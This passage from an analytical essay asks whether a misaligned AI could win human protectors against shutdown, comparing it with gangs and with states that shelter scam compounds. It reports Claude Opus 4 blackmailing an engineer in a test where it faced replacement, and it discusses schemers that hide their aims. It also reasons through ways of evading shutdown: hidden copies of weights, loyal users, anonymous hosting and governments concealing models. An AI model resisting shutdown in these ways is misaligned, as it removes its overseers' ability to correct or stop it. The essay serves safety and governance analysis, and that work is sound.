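The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
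| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

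In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

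Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might use persuasion on the people who audit it, but did not test this. The AI in their experiments argued for positions the researchers had given it, and no participant had to decide whether to keep it running. The participants had agreed to take part, risked at most £1, and had no warning that the other party might be dangerous or have a stake in the outcome. An official considering a shutdown order would know of both possibilities and would have colleagues to consult.

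Persuasion is also a poor substitute for service because its effects fade quickly. A system that wins people over by argument may have to keep talking to them, which it can't do once the developer has switched it off. Someone who has lost the system's help with benefit claims is reminded of the loss every time a form arrives. Persuasion could still delay a decision that officials expected to make within a few weeks.

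### A system that nobody uses has few defenders

A developer can avoid most of this resistance by acting before release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what OpenAI had authorized it to do.

The public had never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so people hadn't grown attached to it or built software that relied on it. OpenAI gave up revenue it had hoped for, but its customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could also keep the model and release it later, so shelving the release wasn't a shutdown. An unreleased model can have defenders inside the company, especially if engineers use it for their own work, but they would have to argue with their managers without support from customers.

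The same decision would be much harder a year after release. By then, some firms would have built the model into their products, signed contracts that depended on it and dismissed staff who used to do its work. These firms would be the small, well-funded group that has the advantage in Olson's argument. They could also ask a court to suspend the shutdown order. An American court would consider whether the challenger was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and how a suspension would affect everyone else. A hospital that couldn't replace the model before the deadline would have a good argument that it faced such harm, but it might still lose if the government had strong evidence of danger.

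A firm that can quickly switch to another supplier has little reason to pay for a long legal fight against a shutdown, and many firms already use models from several developers. The strongest resistance would come from firms that had adapted their work to the model being shut down, and from its developer if the model earned most of the developer's income.

TikTok shows how far such pressure can go, although it isn't an AI agent with its own aims. In March 2024, the app urged its American users to phone Congress about a bill that would ban it unless its Chinese owner sold it. Thousands called, but a House committee approved the bill that same day by 50 votes to 0, and it became law in April. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and the app went offline for less than a day. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and repeatedly extended that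 order until investors completed a deal for the American business in January 2026.

The phone calls to lawmakers failed to stop the TikTok bill and may have annoyed some of them. One official who could decline to enforce the law gave the app a reprieve, after it had gained about 170 million American users. An AI's protectors might likewise have more success persuading the person who carries out a shutdown order than the legislature that allows it.

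### What does a government gain by sheltering a wanted business?

If a developer's government insists on a shutdown, someone may take a copy of the model to a country that doesn't. Governments have sheltered criminal businesses before because of the income they bring. A recent example is the scam compounds of Cambodia and Myanmar, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people abroad through fake romances and investments.

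In 2024 a study group at the United States Institute of Peace estimated that scams based in Cambodia took in more than $12.5 billion a year, about half the size of the country's official economy. For Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar together, it put the total at almost $44 billion. These are rough estimates of what the criminals collect, and nobody knows how much of it reaches officials.

Some of the people behind the compounds had strong political connections. Chen Zhi, whose Prince Group owned banks, hotels and property in Cambodia, had advised two Cambodian prime ministers. American prosecutors charged him in October 2025 with running forced-labour scam compounds, which his company denied. In 2024, the United States sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a senator from the ruling party, over abuses at one of his resorts. In June 2025, Amnesty International identified at least 53 scam compounds in Cambodia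 and accused the government of deliberately ignoring what happened in them. The government rejected the accusation and pointed to its own raids.

In Myanmar, much of the scam industry near the Thai border grew up on land controlled by the Karen National Army, a militia long allied with the country's military. When the US Treasury sanctioned the militia in May 2025, it said the group leased land to scam operators, sold them electricity and provided security. So the militia earned money from its tenants and didn't need to know or care whom they defrauded.

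### When does a host give up its guest?

Both countries acted against the compounds once outside pressure made them more expensive to protect, but the results differed.

In February 2025, after traffickers took a Chinese actor into Myanmar, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several areas across the border. Within weeks, militias there had released about 7,000 people. Many operators switched to generators and satellite internet, and construction at some compounds continued. In October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known sites, and later demolished many of its buildings. More than 1,500 people fled to Thailand, and some operators moved to compounds that the army hadn't raided.

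**Cambodia.** In October 2025, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen and his network, and American prosecutors moved to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion. The same month, the killing of a South Korean student in Cambodia led to public anger in Seoul and a ban on travel to some areas. In January 2026, Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China, which had also been investigating him, although the United States had publicly charged him. His bank went into liquidation. Thousands of people left or escaped from compounds in the following weeks, and the government promised to eliminate the industry.

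These cases suggest that a host gives up its guest when it needs the people applying the pressure more than it needs the guest's money. Thailand supplied the electricity, and China is a vital partner of both governments. Years of criticism from human rights groups had achieved much less. Olson's argument helps to explain the earlier delay, because a few well-connected people received the income while the damage to the country's reputation, tourism and banks fell on everyone else. Sanctions on named individuals shift some of that damage back to the people who benefit.

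Those who shelter a criminal group can also hand over one well-known member and keep the rest of the business. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime warned in 2025 that scam groups were responding to pressure by spreading to other parts of the world. A misaligned AI with copies in several countries would also be able to shift its operations if one of them tried to shut it down.

A government that hosted a misaligned AI would be vulnerable in some of the same ways. Large models need specialised chips that few countries can make, so an embargo on new chips and spare parts would gradually limit how many copies of the AI the government could run. But outsiders might care less about the AI than about the scam compounds, which have victims in dozens of countries and captive workers whose families campaign for their release. An AI that earned its host money from ordinary programming might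 do no visible harm for years, so other governments would have to act on a warning about what it might do later.

### Why shelter an AI if you can copy it?

A government that gets hold of an AI's weights can copy them in hours, run the copy on state computers and try to retrain it to follow orders. It then has the AI's programming, research and hacking skills without having to protect the original system. A militia that shelters a scam boss, by contrast, has to keep him happy because his contacts and know-how leave with him.

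An AI could offer a state its work in return for safety, but once the government had the weights, the AI would have no obvious way to make it keep the bargain. The AI would be in a stronger position if it could keep the weights elsewhere and sell only its services, as closed developers do now. The government would then depend on whoever controlled the servers, and might decide to seize the servers.

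Governments also want capable models for reasons that have little to do with income. In June 2026, for example, American officials restored access to Mythos 5 for selected agencies and firms before anyone else. A government that valued a misaligned model for its hacking skills might keep the model despite sanctions that would persuade the same government to hand over a scam boss.

A government that kept a copy of the model could be a worse problem for anyone trying to carry out a shutdown than a host that openly refused. The government might announce that it had deleted the model but keep the weights on a drive inspectors could not find. It might also believe that retraining had removed the harmful aim when the model had only learned to hide it. The harmful aim would then survive on state computers, even though the original system had lost its bargain and its freedom.

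## Where does the comparison with criminal governance break down?

An AI is easier to copy than a gang, which weakens its position with a government. Most of the other differences between them also make it harder for an AI to turn services into protection, but some do not.

### Force

Violence makes a gang's services work and helps it keep its secrets. The gang can beat a debtor who ignores its ruling and kill a neighbour who talks to the police. An AI has no gunmen, so someone who denounces it can expect to lose its help but not to be attacked.

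Fear matters a great deal when many people share a secret. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people know where someone is running a banned model, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%. If fear cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance that nobody reports it would rise to about 61%. A system that relied on goodwill alone would do better with five helpers than with 500, because five people with a 1% chance each would keep the secret for the year 95% of the time.

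An AI could try to pay a gang to use force on its behalf. The gang would then have leverage over the AI, and could demand more money or take the servers. Hiring the gang would also remove officials' doubts about whether the system was dangerous.

An AI would not need to hire anyone to make threats based on information, because a system that reads people's messages or talks to them knows things they want to hide. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. In the best-known test, it threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if he went ahead with the replacement.

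Blackmail is still a weaker deterrent to informers than a gang's gunmen. A gang can punish an informer after its leader has gone to prison, but if a developer shuts a model down the same evening a user reports it, only another copy or a human helper could publish her secrets. Threatening a user also gives her a reason to want the system gone, which she didn't have while it only helped with her forms.

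### Roots

Many gang members grew up on the streets they control, so a resident who reports one may be sending a cousin or an old schoolfriend to prison. Akerlof and Yellen's model depends on residents' reluctance to do this. Nobody goes to prison just because a developer switches off a model. A resident who thinks the courts are too hard on local boys has no similar reason to spare an AI, though she might want to spare the person who hosts it.

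An AI may know each of its users better than a combo member knows anyone on his block. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study of people who used the companion app Replika. They were more satisfied with their relationship with the AI than with their close friendships, and only close family ranked higher. About 37% called their Replika a partner. These users had chosen the app themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how attached other people would become.

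These ties also connect each user to the AI rather than to other users. Neighbours who shelter a gang member know one another, can agree on a story, and notice who has been talking to the police. Two people on the same street could depend on the same model for years without knowing it. GPT-4o's users did find one another online, but strangers online can't monitor one another the way neighbours can. An AI might therefore have a few supporters as loyal as relatives, but no surrounding community to help them protect it.

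### Knowledge

People in a gang's territory often know where its members sleep and can withhold this from the police. Users of a commercial model usually have no comparable information to withhold. The newsletter article *Grounded* reports that after the June order against Fable 5, requests for the model failed with a message that pointed to Claude Opus 4.8. Customers could not have prevented this by keeping quiet.

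But users' ignorance can also protect an AI that has found a hidden machine to run on. Any neighbour who sees a gang member come home could tell the police where he lives, whereas an AI could serve 10,000 people through an anonymous website without any of them knowing where it runs. Investigators would have to trace the network traffic or the payments, or persuade the machine's owner to talk.

Users do know how the system behaves towards them. If they run it on their own computers, they may be the only people who see its answers, and a regulator may not learn that it gives harmful advice unless one of them reports it. Their silence could therefore delay the investigation that leads to a shutdown order. Silence would help the system much less after the order was issued, whereas a gang's neighbours can still hide a member after a judge has signed the warrant.

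### Replaceability

AI services are much easier to replace than combos. Anyone who wants to take over from a combo needs local contacts, a reputation and probably armed men, and Medellín's city government couldn't displace the combos with 20 months of extra services. By contrast, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists a recommended successor for each model the company has retired. Anthropic retired eight models in 2026, most recently Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommends that customers who used Sonnet 4.5 move to Sonnet 5.5.

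Many of GPT-4o's users denied that any such swap was possible, and a common complaint was that newer models lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Each script was run five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini (a reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (a smaller model in the GPT-5 family). An automated judge based on a language model scored the resulting 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The table gives the average scores for three of them.

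| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing that the user is in danger | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but those in the other two rows probably are not. The result that Keeman and Keeman consider most critical for safety came from a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for noticing the danger fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

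GPT-4o's empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered its occasional outstanding replies and forgot the ordinary ones. o4-mini's scores varied even more, yet it never had a comparable following. The researchers think this is because few ordinary users talked to it, which may be right, but their data can't show it.

The measurements have weaknesses too. The first author's company makes the judge, and nobody has yet compared its scores with clinicians' ratings. The median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room for an especially empathetic model to stand out. The scripted users had no history with the model. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may miss its jokes or its memory of her sister's illness, which the six scores don't measure.

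A developer may release a new model that matches the old one on the quality users say they value and still fail to satisfy them. Someone who wants a benefits form filled in will probably accept the new model, but someone attached to the old model's character may refuse it however well it scores. Officials should also be wary of treating loyalty to a model as evidence that it is good for its users, since people campaigned for one that seems to have been worse at noticing when its users were in danger.

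### Can a developer make the move easier?

Several Anthropic policies could reduce resistance to retiring a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a publicly released model, whereas GPT-4o's users got two weeks. Its promise to preserve weights also covers models used heavily inside the company. When it retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

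In a trial of these interviews, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to give more help to users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a trial page of advice for them. A system that wanted human protectors would have little reason to help its users accept its retirement. But Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* warns that the interview setting can bias a model's answers. A model that wanted to look harmless might also make the same request.

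The update also says that Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it because many users and staff loved it, researchers found it interesting, and Anthropic had considered it the company's most aligned model when it came out. Users' affection therefore seems to have helped keep one model in service without a threat or a lawsuit. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it keeps running. It could also end the arrangement for Opus 3 at any time.

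Some people object to how developers retire models. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. They may instead have just learned to answer more calmly, since Anthropic says it addresses this aversion partly through training. Either way, a calm answer in an interview is weak evidence that a model wouldn't seek protectors.

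Sixty days' notice suits a planned retirement but would be a mistake with a dangerous model, because it would give protectors two months to prepare. A developer could switch such a model off at once and still offer users a replacement, copies of their conversations and a refund. No published test seems to show how much any of these measures reduces resistance.

### Scale

A combo controls only a few blocks, but one model can hold thousands of conversations at once and run as many copies of itself as the available hardware allows. It also has no leader for the police to arrest.

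For a closed model, this is less of an advantage than it seems, because its millions of users all depend on one company's decision to keep it running. By contrast, if the police break up one of Medellín's combos, the others carry on.

Having many helpers protects an AI much better once they hold copies of its weights. One informer can expose a secret that 500 people share, but an authority that wants to eliminate the model has to find every copy. Suppose 100 people each keep a copy without knowing one another, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each copy. The chance that they find all 100 is about one in 38,000. Gangs can survive the loss of a leader, as the Cartel de Tláhuac did, but his successor has to learn the work. A surviving copy of a model has the same abilities as those investigators found, and its holder can make more copies.

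In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) support several legal rights for AI systems but not a right to reproduce, because the systems could soon outnumber people and many cooperating copies might have less reason to keep the peace. But running a large model takes expensive hardware, so the last survivor of 100 copies might help very few people while preserving a harmful aim for years.

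### Motive

Gangs live off the society they govern. They need customers with wages, shops that can afford a fee, and streets quiet enough to trade in, which gives them a reason to limit the damage they do. A misaligned AI might need none of these things to achieve its aim. In Christiano's account, systems that seek influence behave well only while they need people's approval.

Users can't see this difference, so it would do little to stop them from protecting an AI. But it makes protecting the AI a worse bargain for them, because the services could end as soon as the AI no longer needed their protection.

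Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could give AI systems a lasting reason to cooperate. At present an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds it misaligned will want to switch it off or retrain it, and a capable AI that expects this has reason to act first. They model the conflict as a single encounter in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
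|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would fail as a remedy, because it benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it later. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could go to court if the other didn't deliver. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

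This calculation leaves out discounting, or giving less weight to gains that come later or may never come. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total from trade is 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than an attack is worth. Trade is worth more only if that chance is below 0.06%. Anthropic retired Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 within about 14 months of their release, and a model that expected the same might still prefer to attack or to look for protectors.

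The main objection is that legal rights would make a misaligned AI more powerful. With its own bank account, it could lawfully rent servers, hire staff and pay 500 households. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it might buy weapons or influence. They reply that an AI strong enough to be a threat would be in conflict with humans even without rights, and that the law could withdraw its rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. A court could easily apply this condition to a weapons purchase, but it would have more trouble applying it to good wages in the town where the AI's servers are, because paying them is both ordinary business and a way to win friends.

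Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade keeps the peace only while people have something to sell. An AI that did every job better than humans might still pay them to maintain its servers if it was short of chips and had better uses for its computing time. If it was instead short of energy, which people need to stay alive, it would do better to take the energy for itself. The evidence that trade reduces violence comes from dealings between humans, such as the finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today.

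### Could a developer strike a deal with a misaligned model?

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a bargain that wouldn't require new legal rights for AI. Schemers are misaligned AIs that hide their aims and plan how to get around their overseers. The early ones it considers have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. An early schemer would expect its developer to replace it soon with a more capable model, whose aims might well be different.

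The developer would offer to pay money into a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report the security holes it knew about. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people could better check whether the model had kept its word. The trustees might eventually use it to run copies of the model. A model that trusted this offer would need human protectors less, because it could get something it wanted by cooperating with its developer.

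But the model might have little reason to trust the offer. After the model revealed its aims, the company could retrain it and refuse to pay, and by default the model wouldn't remember the negotiation. The company couldn't easily check what the model did out of sight. Redwood Research considers making promises credible the central difficulty, and hopes that a well-known foundation and a record of paying would help. It also accepts that a more powerful AI with open-ended ambitions might ignore the offer and try to take over.

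Governments have also made deals with gangs. The Salvadoran truces reduced violence but gave the gangs more influence in national politics, and a foundation for misaligned models could have a similar effect. Its trustees would have money and a duty to advance a misaligned model's interests, so they would be protectors of a kind, although they would act openly and within the law.

The table compares an AI's chances of gaining protection with a gang's.

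| Difference | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Harder for an AI | Good for gangs, but only fictional tests of AI blackmail |
| Roots | Harder across a neighbourhood, perhaps not with a few devoted users | Moderate, mostly from people who chose a companion app |
| Knowledge | Harder with closed models, mixed with hidden copies | Good for closed models, no known cases of hidden copies |
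| Replaceability | Harder for practical services, less so for companionship | Mixed, because users and automated scores disagree |
| Scale | Easier once others hold the weights, little help before | Good for closed models, mostly reasoning for copies |
| Motive | Little effect on gaining protection, but worse for the protectors | Weak, from theory and simple models |
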